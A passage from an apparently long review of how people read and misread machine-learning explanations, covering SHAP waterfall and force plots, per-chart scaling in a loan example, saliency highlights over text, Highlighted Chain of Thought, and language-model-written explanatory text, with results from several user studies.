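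$$IG(Y, X) = H(Y) - I(X;Y)$$

Here $H(Y)$ is the amount of intelligible information in $Y$, and $I(X;Y)$ is the amount it shares with $X$. Xuan and colleagues expect $H$ to grow more and more slowly as an explanation gets longer, because people have trouble taking in the additional content. The notation comes from information theory, but the proposal is less exact than the notation implies. They suggest that $H$ could depend on things like length and the number of features, but don't specify how to calculate it from them.

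The loan chart would be more useful alongside the sentence "If you had owed half as much, we would have approved your loan." The chart alone led the applicant to pay off everything she owed, which didn't get her the loan. The sentence would have prevented that, but without the chart she might have assumed that her credit history was fine. The chart's 14-point bar shows that it wasn't. Even together, the chart and the sentence leave out that a longer history alone would have been enough.

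Xuan and colleagues have not yet tested their proposal on users, but they plan to compare pairs of explanations with simple disclaimers. The comparison would be more useful if it included cases where the model is wrong, because a second explanation adds length, and length made people more confident in answers whether or not the answers were right. A single sentence addressing the most likely false inference may provide most of the benefit of a second explanation, with less risk of unwarranted confidence.

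### What people like and what helps them

Designers often choose the level of detail by asking users what they prefer. Like all self-ratings, these preferences may not match how well users perform, and several studies of detail and layout have found such a mismatch.

Kraft and colleagues studied eight professional sleep scorers, who mark brief disturbances called arousals in overnight recordings of patients. An AI suggested where arousals began. In some conditions it gave only its suggestions, and in others it also showed its confidence and a chart of the data behind each suggestion. Scorers could set this chart to brief, medium or detailed, and each more detailed setting marked more points in the recording as relevant.

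The scorers rated the AI's usefulness at 9.0 out of 10 with explanations and 7.4 without, and their trust in it at 8.8 with and 7.3 without. They also took longer with explanations. When they used the AI to review their own completed scoring, the median time was 66 minutes with explanations and 38 without. When they had its suggestions from the start, the median was 36 minutes with explanations and 18 without.

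It is less clear whether the explanations made them more accurate. Kraft and colleagues report an average improvement of 18%, and 30% when scorers used the AI for review. Both figures are based on the scorers' accuracy divided by the AI's own accuracy on the same recording. Each condition used a different patient's recording, and the AI did worse on the two that came with explanations, which raises the ratio even if the scorers do no better. Without the division, the scorers' accuracy when they used the AI for review was 0.59 with explanations and 0.52 without, on a scale from 0 to 1 that reflects both missed arousals and false alarms. When they had the AI's help from the start, their accuracy was lower with explanations (0.54) than without (0.58).

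Those scores compare people with the clinic's own annotations, which the AI had learned to imitate. When Kraft and colleagues used the consensus of the scorers themselves as the standard instead, the average score was 0.57 both before and after reviewing with the AI. In review, the scorers added more arousals when they had explanations, and they could not reliably tell the AI's good suggestions from its bad ones. The charts may have encouraged this, since they showed the data that counted towards an arousal but not the data that counted against it.

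Six of the eight scorers preferred to have the AI's suggestions from the start, but the scorers came closer to the number of arousals in the clinic's annotations when they scored the recording themselves first and then used the AI for review. The scorers also said which of the three levels of detail they found most useful, but the study did not compare their accuracy at each level, so it gives designers no evidence that the preferred level is also the best.

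The maths students show a similar mismatch. Those who used segmented text found the wrong step 13 percentage points more often than those who used plain text, but both groups gave their format similarly low ratings for helping them understand the solution and find errors. Friedman and colleagues cite a note-taking study in which people preferred more AI help because it took less effort, but did best on a test after an intermediate amount.

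People's preferences also shape what models write, because models are trained on human ratings that tend to favour longer answers. Steyvers and colleagues offer this as one possible reason why explanations sound more certain than the model's own probabilities warrant. Another is that once a model has written an answer, the text most likely to follow is text that supports it. If the first reason is right, asking users whether they want more detail and then training on their replies will make the problem worse.

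## Charts of what drove a decision

The SHAP values behind the loan refusal fit in a small table:

| Input | Change in estimated risk |
|---|---|
| High debt | +22 points |
| Short credit history | +14 points |
| Income | −4 points |

Adding the contributions in the table to the average estimate of 30% gives the applicant's estimate of 62%. A table like this is hard to misread, but the reader has to compare the numbers herself. A chart shows them as positions, lengths and colours that she can compare at a glance, but she can draw wrong conclusions about the model from them.

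### Waterfall plots and force plots

SHAP is also the name of the software package that calculates these values, and it can draw them as a waterfall plot. In this rough text version, each plus or minus sign is one percentage point:

```
                 20        30        40        50        60
Debt                                 ++++++++++++++++++++++ 62%
Credit history         ++++++++++++++
Income                 ----
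                           30% (average)
```

According to its documentation, SHAP's *waterfall plot* starts at the bottom with the model's average output, and each row moves the total up or down until it reaches the output for this case. Longer bars show larger contributions. Red bars show inputs that raised the output, and blue bars show inputs that lowered it. The largest contribution appears at the top.

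Horizontal position is the easiest of these to misread. The debt bar runs from 40 to 62, but the 40 is only where two bars meet when the software stacks them by size. The bar's position seems to confirm the applicant's mistaken belief that paying off her debt would lower the estimate to 40%. The stacking also makes it look as if the model processed her income first and her debt last.

A force plot puts the same contributions on a single line:

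```
20        30        40        50        60        70
      ++ history ++|+++++++ debt ++++++++|---- income
```

The red segments are on the left and the blue ones on the right, and they meet at the prediction, 62. Larger contributions are closer to that point. SHAP's function reference describes the base value, here 30, as the value that the contributions start from, but in this plot 30 falls inside the segment for credit history. A reader could mistake the bar's full range, 26 to 66, for a margin of error. Income, the only input that helped the applicant, is at the high-risk end of the line.

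The colours in both plots are easy to misread because red means "higher output" whether the model predicts default, which is bad for the applicant, or repayment, which is good for her. ELI5, another explanation package, uses green for contributions that raise the output and red for those that lower it, so an officer who switches tools has to relearn what red means.

Charts that cover many cases at once are harder still to read. A SHAP beeswarm plot has a row for each input, with a dot in every row for each applicant. The dot's position shows how much the input contributed, and its colour shows whether the input's value was high or low. *Enhancing XAI Interpretation through a Reverse Mapping from Insights to Visualizations* (Nuthalapati, Hinds and colleagues, 2025) describes the typical mistake of reading an input's value from the dot's position instead of its colour. Someone who does this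 with the lender's plot will think that dots far to the right in the debt row are applicants with large debts, when they are applicants whose debt raised the estimate a lot.

### Units and missing bars

The numbers on the axis may not be percentages. For XGBoost, a widely used kind of model, SHAP by default draws classifier outputs in log-odds, the logarithm of the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. The applicant's 62% becomes

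$$\ln\frac{0.62}{0.38} = 0.49$$

which looks very much like 49%. Bars of equal length also stop meaning equal changes in risk. A bar of length 1 takes an estimate from 50% to 73%, but it takes an estimate of 95% only to 98%.

Some inputs may not have their own bar. A SHAP waterfall plot shows at most ten rows by default, combining the smallest contributions into one row if there are too many inputs. That row can be short because those inputs hardly mattered or because large positive and negative contributions cancelled out. The force plot described in *Force plots*, a documentation page from the data-storage company Snowflake, omits any input that accounts for less than 5% of the total. If a model had 30 inputs that contributed equally, each would account for 3.3%, so the chart would be empty.

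A correct chart can easily suggest a false general rule. In an example from SHAP's documentation, a model predicts whether someone earned over $50,000 a year, and for one person, a capital gain of $2,174 sharply lowers the prediction. A second chart, covering many people, shows that only small gains lower the prediction compared with no gain at all. A reader who saw only the first chart might infer that investment profits in general are a sign of low income. According to the documentation, explaining the pattern would still take a closer look at the data.

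### Two applicants, one picture

A second applicant has contributions of +2.2, +1.4 and −0.4 points for the same three inputs. His estimate is 33.2%, which is under the lender's 40% limit, so he gets the loan.

Suppose the lender's software stretches every chart until its longest bar fills the available width. It draws each contribution $\phi_i$ with a length of

$$w_i = \frac{\phi_i}{\max_j |\phi_j|}$$

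where the bottom of the fraction is the largest contribution in that case, ignoring its sign. For the woman, the software divides by 22, and for the man, by 2.2. Both get bars of 1, 0.64 and −0.18. Unless the chart also prints the values, the refused applicant and the accepted one receive exactly the same picture.

The remedy is to divide by the same number for everyone and label the axis. With a fixed scale of 40 points:

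| | Woman's bar, stretched | Man's bar, stretched | Woman's bar, fixed | Man's bar, fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debt | 100% | 100% | 55% | 5.5% |
| Credit history | 64% | 64% | 35% | 3.5% |
| Income | −18% | −18% | −10% | −1% |

On the fixed scale, the man's short bars correctly show that he is close to average. If they were stretched, the bar for his debt would fill the page and wrongly suggest that he was nearly refused the loan because of it. The case for stretching is that it makes the proportions within one application as easy to see as possible, and that an applicant has only her own chart to look at.

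A fixed scale has drawbacks too. If the full width is 10 centimetres, the man's income bar is only one millimetre long, so the chart should print the number beside it. Whoever chooses the scale also has to leave room for rare large contributions, such as a bankruptcy, and the more room they leave, the shorter everyone else's bars become. If an occasional contribution doesn't fit, it is better to draw a visibly broken bar with its value printed than to rescale that one chart.

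Keeping the rows in the same order similarly helps a loan officer, because she can compare debt across charts without searching for it. The documentation for the decision plot, another SHAP chart, has a section on keeping both order and scale the same between plots.

### Data scientists and their own charts

People who build models for a living can make these mistakes too. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) watched 11 data scientists, each with a printed tutorial, use such charts to examine a model that predicted people's incomes. Five used SHAP. The other six used a tool for a simpler kind of model that adds up a separate curve for each input, so its charts show the model itself.

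The researchers had damaged the data in ways that data scientists had told them were common, and then asked about the affected inputs:

| Planted problem | Noticed by |
|---|---|
| Some high earners' ages replaced with 38, the average | 4 of 11 |
| One kind of employer listed under three names | 1 of 11 |
| Education recorded in two columns | 3 of 11 |
| Working hours grouped into arbitrary bands | 3 of 11 |

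Most participants missed the first problem, even though it produced a spike at age 38 in the model's predictions and the researchers asked specifically about age and income. They did better when asked whether a model trained on 1994 data would work today. Ten saw the difficulty, although they hardly needed a chart to see it.

Kaur and colleagues followed this with a survey of 197 data scientists. They conclude that data scientists trusted the tools too much and misused them, partly because the charts existed and the tools were publicly available. Few participants could accurately describe what the charts showed. Many leaned towards deploying a model even after noticing something suspicious about it, and even when the researchers had manipulated the explanations to make no sense. More experienced participants did this less. The observation study does show that people who can draw a SHAP plot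 can't be relied on to read it correctly. But it had no group working without charts, so it can't show that the charts made anyone worse at finding faults.

Nuthalapati and colleagues tried having readers check their interpretations of charts with software. A reader types what she thinks a chart shows, and a language model turns it into a precise claim. The software then marks the relevant parts of the chart or draws one better suited to the claim. In their example, a reader looks at a scatter plot and says that blood pressure contributes to a worse diabetes prediction in most patients. The software draws the patients with positive and negative contributions as two clusters, and the negative cluster is larger. In a preliminary test with 25 people, those who had missed an error in a statement caught it 56% of the time after seeing the improved chart. The test didn't check whether some would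 have caught it by looking at the first chart again.

### When a clearer chart lowers trust

In *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (2025), the largest comparison of these charts, Kaufman, Endres and colleagues trained a loan model on US census data. The model discriminated against women, approving loans for 24% of men and 1.4% of women in a test set. The researchers then ran eleven surveys with 818 people in total, most of whom knew little or nothing about machine learning.

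Each person saw seven decisions by the model, all explained with the same kind of chart. In one, a man and a woman had identical inputs apart from gender, and only one of them got the loan. People answered comprehension questions about what the model would decide, which input mattered most and which inputs pushed towards yes or no. They also answered four yes-or-no questions about perceived bias, such as whether the model was fair, and gave five ratings of trust, including how far they would trust the model to decide on a loan for them.

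The first 438 people saw one of six existing designs. Besides the two SHAP plots, these were:

- LIME, a bar chart with bars in two directions, the predicted probabilities and a table of the applicant's details.
- ELI5, a coloured table of contributions.
- Ceteris-paribus profiles, a separate graph for each input showing how the output would change if only that input changed.
- Anchors, mostly text, which gives a rule under which the model nearly always makes the same decision.

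Higher scores mean more of each quality, but the three columns use different scales:

| Design | Comprehension | Perceived bias | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 41.2 | 14.2 | 50.2 |
| SHAP waterfall | 39.7 | 12.6 | 52.0 |
| SHAP force | 38.7 | 15.0 | 45.8 |
| ELI5 | 36.3 | 13.9 | 51.4 |
| Ceteris-paribus profiles | 23.9 | 10.5 | 58.3 |
| Anchors | 23.0 | 11.9 | 53.9 |

The two designs people understood least were the two they trusted most. Across individuals, the correlation between comprehension and trust was −0.28, where −1 is a perfect inverse relationship and 0 is no relationship.

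Perceived bias accounts for nearly all of the link between better comprehension and lower trust in Kaufman and colleagues' statistical model. Each extra point of comprehension went with 0.27 more points of perceived bias, and each point of perceived bias went with 2.35 fewer points of trust. Multiplying the two gives a loss of about 0.63 points of trust for each point of comprehension. With perceived bias included in the model, comprehension had no significant relationship with trust. People who understood the charts could see that the AI was using the applicant's sex, and they trusted it less for that reason.

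A model that approves one woman in seventy deserves less trust than its users gave it when they couldn't tell what it was doing, so it would be odd to count the lower trust as a failure of the charts.

The other 380 people took part in experiments that changed one thing at a time. The effects below are in standard deviations, where 0.2 conventionally counts as small and 0.5 as medium:

| Change | Comprehension | Perceived bias | Trust |
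|---|---|---|---|
| Added explicit values to the ceteris-paribus graphs | +0.68 | +0.22 | −0.26 |
| Replaced the biased model with a fairer one | −0.16 | −0.33 | +0.44 |
| Made the chart more complicated, same biased model | −0.07 | −0.27 | +0.20 |

In the second row, people who saw the fairer model through an equally detailed chart trusted it more, so a clear chart doesn't lower trust in every model. The third row, which is more worrying, compares a simple chart without axes to a version that also let people open extra graphs by moving the mouse over each input. The extra graphs hardly affected comprehension, but they made the same biased model seem fairer and more trustworthy. A lender that wanted fewer complaints could choose the more complicated version and truthfully say that it was giving applicants more information.

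These effects are small compared with the effect of self-interest. Participants trusted the model 1.26 standard deviations more if they thought it would give them a loan, or if they agreed that it shouldn't.

The study has some weaknesses. The comprehension questions suit charts that rank the inputs. Ceteris-paribus profiles aren't designed to do that, so their score may overstate how confusing they are. The statements "This model is fair" and "This model is accurate" are also similar enough that a general liking or disliking could affect both the bias score and the trust score. Some people called even the fairer model discriminatory because sex and age appeared in the chart. Listing sex as an input may therefore have been enough to arouse suspicion, whereas a bias that worked through postcodes would be harder to spot.

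When people were asked what had helped most with the comprehension questions, 186 mentioned colour and 109 mentioned bars, but only 37 mentioned the axes and 16 the base value. A lender that stretches each chart and uses a labelled axis to prevent misunderstanding is therefore relying on a feature that few readers mentioned as helpful.

### Tables, charts and text

Kaufman and colleagues used the same ranking and contribution values in every design that displayed them, so the same study also offers a rough comparison of tables and charts. The ELI5 table differed from the SHAP plots mainly in presentation, and it scored only two to three points lower on comprehension. A lender explaining three inputs could reasonably use a table instead of a chart.

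Anchors, the design closest to a written explanation, had the lowest comprehension score. But it gives rules instead of feature contributions, so its score doesn't show that text is worse than a chart with the same content. In *Mind the XAI Gap*, cited by Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026) in *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, 56 people rated text from a language model as clearer and easier to use than LIME charts.

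Designers can combine charts with text. Chromik, in *Making SHAP Rap* (2021), tested this with 16 people, using an invented lending platform and a shaded table like those in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* Box plots showed how each fact about a borrower usually affected predictions, and short texts appeared when people moved the mouse over parts of the display. Several participants praised the texts, and one said that everyone would understand them. Eleven felt that they knew at least which inputs mattered most. But when participants had to predict the model's output for six borrowers, six of the 16 did worse than random guessing. Everyone had the texts, so the study can't show whether they helped.

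Truss and colleagues compared charts with and without text. In August 2026 they recruited 128 people, who looked at seven explanations, including SHAP and LIME charts and a heatmap of a circuit board. Everyone saw all seven twice, once without text and once with text written by GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, in random order. After each one, they rated two statements from 1 to 5, one about understanding how the model worked and one about trusting its prediction.

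With text, average understanding rose from 3.61 to 3.96 and trust from 3.76 to 4.01. Understanding rose in all seven cases, and people who rarely used such charts gained the most. Gains were similar in an earlier run with 63 people, which used text from GPT-4o, a much older model.

Both outcomes are self-ratings, and nobody had to answer a question about a chart, predict an output or find a mistake. Truss and colleagues accept that the text may have improved understanding or only created an illusion of it. The second possibility is hard to dismiss because the text for the circuit board was nearly 200 words long, yet pages with text took people only about 5% longer on average, a difference that was not statistically significant. People may have read the text instead of studying the chart, or they may have skimmed it.

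The text also included a general argument for the system. The researchers had instructed GPT-5.6 Sol to present the chart as support for human decisions and to mention any known improvements in accuracy. For the circuit board, it wrote that heatmaps had raised inspectors' detection of defects from 82% to 93%. A general argument like this would be just as persuasive beside a wrong prediction.

### Generated text as a trust cue

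Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Without Usefulness*, tested whether such text improves performance on tasks. They concluded that it serves more as a cue to trust than as help with a decision. But the language models that wrote the texts, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, also made all 2,730 judgments in place of human readers.

The texts described SHAP values for forecasts of a household's weekly electricity use. The models also received the underlying numbers, with or without the text:

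| Task | Correct without text | Correct with text |
|---|---|---|
| Judge how large the forecast's error was | 41.7% | 39.2% |
| Predict how changed inputs would affect the forecast | 53.3% | 57.9% |
| Judge the error after seeing five worked examples | 36.4% | 40.5% |
| Accept a forecast made from sound data | 95.0% | 98.3% |
| Reject a forecast made from corrupted data | 30.0% | 15.0% |

Only the last difference was clearly significant. For those forecasts, the researchers had falsified the figures for previous weeks, making winter use too low and summer use too high. The texts accurately described how the false figures had produced the forecast, but didn't mention that those figures were strange for the season. A letter would have the same fault if it explained that an applicant was refused because of a debt recorded under their name, when the debt was someone else's.

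In another test, Lukassen and colleagues sometimes supplied a text about a different week. Average confidence on a five-point scale was 3.81 without text, 3.95 with the right text and 3.90 with the wrong one. They infer that having any text at all raised confidence. But the differences are small, and the difference between the wrong text and no text narrowly missed statistical significance.

Language models are poor substitutes for people here. A summary may greatly help a person who can't read a SHAP chart, but it adds little for a model that can already read the list of values. The lack of benefit for models is therefore weak evidence about whether a summary would help a loan applicant. The corrupted forecasts are a better reason for concern, because people also tend to accept fluent reasons for wrong answers, but nobody has yet repeated that test with human readers. An experiment that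 gave people Truss and colleagues' charts, with and without text, and asked them to find planted errors would be more informative than either study.

Until someone tests this, the safest text to put beside a chart is something the chart doesn't show. For example, if a lender's software stretches every chart to the same width, small effects can look large, so the text should tell an applicant with a 33.2% estimate that no single input moved it by more than three percentage points.

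## Highlighted and bold words in text

Loan files contain notes as well as numbers. Suppose an officer writes this one:

> Customer says she cleared her car loan in March, but her February statement shows $9,000 still owing.

A model reads the note and labels it "debt outstanding". Software could highlight part of the sentence for any of three reasons, and each reason picks out different words:

| What the highlight means | Words it marks |
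|---|---|
| This word changed the model's output the most | "says" |
| This passage supports the answer | "$9,000 still owing" |
| The reader should look here | "February" |

In this example, "says" affected the output because the model learned from notes in which officers used the word when they doubted a customer. Anyone supporting the label would quote "$9,000 still owing". A colleague ought to notice "February", because a February statement can't show whether the customer paid off the loan in March. The label may be wrong, and a reader is more likely to realise this if the software highlights "February".

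If the software uses yellow for all three purposes, the reader has to guess which one a highlight serves, and may guess from her own habits. *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text* (Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues, 2022) lists several reasons people mark text, such as to memorise it, summarise it for later or flag something surprising. Someone who highlights textbooks to summarise them may take a model's highlights for a summary too. A short label, such as "words that changed the result most", would prevent that mistake, but people also misread highlights when they know what the colour means.

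### Misreading correct colours

Schuff and colleagues showed 50 crowd workers 150 short sentences from online reviews. Deeper red shading marked words that had supposedly had more influence on a model that judged whether reviews were positive or negative. The workers rated one word in each sentence from 1 to 7 for its importance to the model.

The researchers had assigned the shades at random, which made it possible to separate people's responses to the colour from their responses to the word. A real model would tend to give emotional words deeper colours, making the two effects hard to tell apart.

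Colour had by far the largest effect on the ratings, so people mostly read the highlights as intended. But two words in the same shade should get the same rating, and often they didn't. The researchers repeated the experiment with 25 German speakers and a fact-checking task. They then ran it in English with 60 people, using real scores from an attribution method called integrated gradients. Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues (2023), in *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations*, later tested many of the same factors on sentences from Wikipedia. The table shows which factors had a statistically significant effect on the ratings:

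| Factor | English reviews, random scores | German, random scores | English reviews, real scores | Wikipedia, random scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the word | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Length of the sentence | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Position in the session | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Capital letters | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| How the shade ranked in its sentence | Yes | No | Yes | No |

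Word length was the only factor that affected ratings every time. In the first English study, ratings rose with length up to about eight letters and then fell, while in German they levelled off at around 15. Words in long sentences got lower ratings. Ratings also rose gradually over the session, perhaps because people gave lower ratings at first to leave room for deeper colours. In the German study, words entirely in capitals got the highest ratings, other things being equal.

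Some workers commented that they judged a word's colour against the other words in the sentence, and the last row of the table reflects this habit. One gave "Best" a 2 because other words in the sentence were a deeper red. The same kind of relative judgement makes charts misleading when software scales each one separately.

People's own opinions about which words matter also affected the ratings. In the first study, strongly positive or negative words got higher ratings than neutral words of the same colour. One worker saw a full stop marked in red, couldn't think why it would matter, and gave it a 3. Rating the full stop this way is less clearly a mistake than rating a word by its length, since anyone might doubt a highlight that presents punctuation as decisive. But models can rely on punctuation, and readers who discount every highlight that seems implausible will miss the cases where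 a model does.

### Equal scores for "not" and "disappointing"

Suppose a model labels the review "The hotel was not disappointing" as positive. An attribution method gives "not" and "disappointing" equal scores, and the software colours both words the same shade of red.

In a font where every letter has the same width, "disappointing" gets more than four times as much red as "not", because it has 13 letters and "not" has three. It also expresses a strong feeling, while "not" expresses hardly any. The studies suggest that people would therefore rate "disappointing" as more important to the model. Most of that difference may come from the feeling, because 13 letters is well past the length at which English ratings peaked. (Nobody tested this particular pair.)

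A reader who underestimates the importance of "not" may conclude that the model relied mainly on the complaint and got the label right by luck. She would then expect it to fail on other reviews containing "not", although the equal scores don't support that expectation.

### Bars and corrected colours

Schuff and colleagues tried two ways of reducing these errors, both in the study with real scores.

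One approach was to replace the colours with bars, drawn separately from the text, so that a long word took up no more of the chart than a short one. With the bars, word length had practically no effect on the ratings.

The other approach was to adjust the colours. The researchers used the results of their first study to predict which words people would overrate or underrate, then made those words lighter or darker, repeating this to shrink the predicted error. This removed the rise in ratings over the session, but the rise had not been statistically significant with ordinary colours in this study, so there may have been little to remove. The adjusted colours also introduced a new effect of word length, which distorted ratings as much as the old one.

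Neither method removed most of the other effects. Schuff and colleagues had expected the bars to stop people from judging words relative to each other, because every bar had the same fixed top and bottom, but they saw no improvement.

Another drawback of adjusted colours is that they no longer match the scores. In the hotel review, "not" would probably become darker than "disappointing" even though their scores are equal, and the correction would then mislead a reader who took the colours at face value. Bars don't have this problem, but they take up more space, and a reader has to look back and forth between them and the text.

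### Neighbouring words

A word's apparent importance can also depend on the colour of the word beside it. To test this, Jacovi and colleagues asked 100 people to rate words in Wikipedia sentences. Of these people, 64 saw colours based on random scores and the other 36 saw colours based on SHAP values.

With random scores, the colour of the left-hand word in a common phrase tended to pull the rating of the right-hand word towards it. In "credit history", for example, a dark "credit" could make "history" seem more important than its own shade indicated. When neighbouring words didn't form a phrase, a dark word made the one next to it seem less important.

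With SHAP values, neighbouring words still affected people's ratings. Within a phrase, the influence came from the right-hand word, which moved some ratings closer to its own and others further away. Because the direction varies, a designer can't correct for the effect. Jacovi and colleagues question whether software should highlight single words at all. It could instead colour a phrase like "credit history" as a unit, but the designer would have to decide how to combine the two words' scores.

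### Highlighted Chain of Thought

Highlights can also mark the facts that support an answer. Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues (2025), in *HoT*, proposed a method for this called Highlighted Chain of Thought. (A chain of thought is the step-by-step reasoning that a language model writes before its answer.)

The model first repeats the question and puts a numbered tag around each key fact. It then writes its reasoning, using the same numbers to tag the phrases that draw on those facts. Ordinary software turns the tags into colours, so each fact in the question has the same colour as the phrases in the answer that draw on it.

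The model learns the format from eight worked examples for each type of question. The researchers tagged 15 examples by hand, counting a phrase as a key fact if nobody could answer the question without it. They then had GPT-4o tag the examples for each type of question in the same way.

Tagging raised five models' own accuracy by an average of 2 to 3 percentage points on most groups of tasks, and by about 11 points on a group of trick questions. But the tags are generated text like the rest of the answer, so they don't prove that a marked fact influenced the answer. When the researchers moved the tags to random phrases in the worked examples' answers, accuracy was about 2 points lower than with correct tags, but still about 1 point higher than with no tags. Some of the remaining benefit may have come from repeating the question, which helped even without tags.

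To test whether the highlights helped people, the researchers recruited 63 students. Each student judged whether ten answers were correct, using only the reasoning on the screen and no scratch paper. The questions tested arithmetic or reading comprehension, and half the answers in the pool were wrong. Some students saw only highlighted answers, and the others saw the same answers without highlights. Everyone had at most two minutes per question.

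| | With highlights | Without highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per answer | 47.3 seconds | 62.4 seconds |
| Right answers judged correctly | 84.5% | 78.8% |
| Wrong answers judged correctly | 54.8% | 72.2% |

The highlights cut checking time by nearly 25%, but they also raised over-reliance. Students accepted 45% of the wrong answers with highlights and 28% without them.

The 17-point loss on wrong answers was almost three times the 6-point gain on right ones. Scores varied a lot and each group had only about 30 students, so the gain could easily be due to chance, but the loss is less likely to be.

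The scoring may have exaggerated both differences. If a student ran out of time, the researchers recorded that she had judged the answer to be wrong. Students without highlights were slower and so probably ran out of time more often, which would have lowered their score on right answers and raised it on wrong ones.

If the figures are taken at face value, highlights improve overall accuracy only when the model is right more than about 75% of the time. Nguyen and colleagues point out that models usually do better than that. They estimate that highlights improve accuracy by an average of 3.3 points across 17 sets of questions, partly because the models gave more right answers when they used tags. On a set of spatial puzzles that the models often got wrong, they estimate that highlights lower accuracy by about 2 points.

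Suppose a model gives 100 answers and ten are wrong. With highlights, people would judge about 82 answers correctly, compared with 78 without. But they would accept four or five of the wrong answers instead of about three. A loan officer who rejects a correct answer has to check it again, whereas one who accepts a wrong answer may wrongly refuse someone a loan.

### Why highlights can speed checking and hide errors

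Readers check an answer partly by confirming that its numbers match those in the question. Matching colours make this quick because readers don't have to search for each number. But an answer can still be wrong even if all its numbers match.

Nguyen and colleagues give examples of wrong answers that students accepted. One question asked how many field goals an American football player had kicked in the last quarter. The passage mentioned kicks of 46 and 19 yards, then a 37-yard kick that ended the game. The model highlighted the first two and answered "two". A student who followed the highlights would have found two kicks, matching the answer, and could easily have missed the third, which wasn't highlighted.

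In another example, the model correctly highlighted the facts in the question needed to work out how long fog would take to cover a city, but then multiplied 17 by 241 and got 4,100 instead of 4,097. The highlights did not cover the multiplication, where the model made its mistake.

Highlights like these can therefore draw attention away from a missing fact or a bad calculation. They may also make an answer look better supported, as citations can even when readers haven't opened them. Nguyen and colleagues think something like this happened, but their study can't separate it from the effect on attention.

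In Zhou and colleagues' study, by contrast, maths students found more mistakes in layouts with matching colours. Other features of those layouts may have helped, but the students also had to name the step containing the mistake, which gave them a reason to read the steps between the coloured figures. Nguyen and colleagues asked only whether the answer was correct. A system could ask users to identify a doubtful step before accepting an answer, though this would take up some of the time that highlights save.

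Software could also mark relevant facts that the answer left out. If it had given the third field goal a different colour, a student might have wondered why the answer didn't count it. But a model that missed a fact when answering may miss it again when prompted to list omissions. Highlights that mark doubt instead of support would have a similar problem if the model couldn't identify the doubtful parts.

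### Highlights without reasons

Readers often want to know why a word is highlighted when it doesn't obviously matter. *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues, 2026) compared highlights with written reasons for a system that detects fake reviews. The 166 participants looked at six reviews, each with both kinds of explanation.

One fake review praised a children's product. The writer said it was a Christmas present for a daughter and, a few sentences later, a birthday present for a son. The highlighted explanation coloured individual words in the review. The written explanation, by ChatGPT, listed reasons for suspicion, including the conflicting stories, generic praise and awkward grammar.

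Participants compared the two on a scale from −2, much better highlights, to +2, much better written reasons:

| Quality | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Satisfaction | 1.33 |
| Ease of understanding | 1.31 |
| Trust | 1.22 |
| Help with the decision | 1.20 |
| Persuasiveness | 1.04 |
| Less mental effort | 0.83 |

All six averages favoured the written reasons, but the first five ratings were so closely related that they may mostly reflect one general preference. Many participants found the highlights confusing or arbitrary. One wanted "a short note next to the highlights" to explain why the words were relevant. Others suggested combining a brief explanation with a few highlights, and a small number liked highlights on their own because they were quick to read.

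The study gives good evidence that people want reasons, but it doesn't show that the reasons help them. Every review had the correct label, so a more persuasive explanation could only push people towards the right answer. The researchers had also told ChatGPT to be "convincing" and "trustworthy", which could have increased over-reliance if the labels had been wrong.

The comparison also wasn't quite fair to highlights. In the example Naveed and colleagues publish, the highlighted review has lost its capital letters and punctuation, which makes it harder to read. The highlights also showed what had influenced a specialised classifier, while the written reasons came from ChatGPT, which made its own judgement and explained it using clues people mentioned in interviews, such as contradictions and a promotional tone.

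Those clues make the explanation plausible, but it may still not be faithful to what the classifier relied on. Naveed and colleagues accept this because they think an explanation should above all make sense to its users. That aim is reasonable for a shopper deciding whether to believe a review, because she can check for herself that the writer gave two different accounts, even if the classifier relied on something else.

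Someone deciding whether to trust a classifier needs to know if it relies on arbitrary words, and a sensible list of reasons would hide that. A note beside a highlight should therefore make clear whether the highlight gives a reason to suspect the review or shows what influenced the classifier. In a loan file, a note beside "February" could read, "This statement is older than the payment," which gives a loan officer something to check. A note beside "says" could explain that the word raised the model's score, which would help someone testing the model.

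### Bold type, headings and numbered steps

Language models also emphasise parts of their answers with bold type and headings, and often present instructions as numbered steps. The steps can look equally reliable even when one is wrong.

Khurana, Subramonyam and Chilana (2024), in *Why and When LLM-Based Assistants Can Go Wrong*, had 16 people carry out tasks in PowerPoint and Excel with help from two assistants based on GPT-4. One was a standard chatbot. The other also drew on the software's documentation and suggested better ways to phrase requests. The results for PowerPoint were:

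| Assistant | Accuracy of its help, as scored by experts | People who thought its help was accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Standard chatbot | 37.5% | 8 of 16 |
| With documentation | 64.4% | 12 of 16 |

Nobody completed a task in either program. One participant asked how to make a shape move in a zigzag. The chatbot replied with a numbered list whose fifth step was to choose "zigzag" from a menu that had no such option. That step looked just like the ones before it, such as opening the Insert tab and choosing a shape.

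One participant couldn't find an option and wondered why users had to look for it. More than half the participants had trouble matching wrong instructions to what they saw in the software. Some blamed their inexperience, and some suspected they had a different version of the program. Only three recognised that the model's output might not be factual. So people who are unsure of their own skills may not doubt the instructions even when a step visibly fails.

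Khurana and colleagues didn't compare the numbered instructions with the same instructions in ordinary paragraphs, so we can't tell whether the numbering made people trust the help. Participants gave other reasons for believing the assistants, such as always getting an answer that looked relevant.

Separate steps may also make mistakes easier to find. They seemed to help Zhou and colleagues' maths students do so, but those students could check each step against the problem. A PowerPoint user who doesn't know the menus can't check the steps this way, and a screenshot of the right menu would probably help her more than a change of format. Several of Khurana and colleagues' participants wanted that kind of visual guidance.

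Bold type can cause trouble even when every word is true. Suppose a language model formats the lender's warning to the refused applicant like this:

> We can't promise that **paying off your debt** would be enough.

The phrase in bold names the subject of the sentence. An applicant who skims the letter may read only those four words and take them as advice. A heading such as "How to get approved" would encourage the same misreading. If the lender wants to emphasise the warning, it should put the whole sentence in bold.

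## Heatmaps over images

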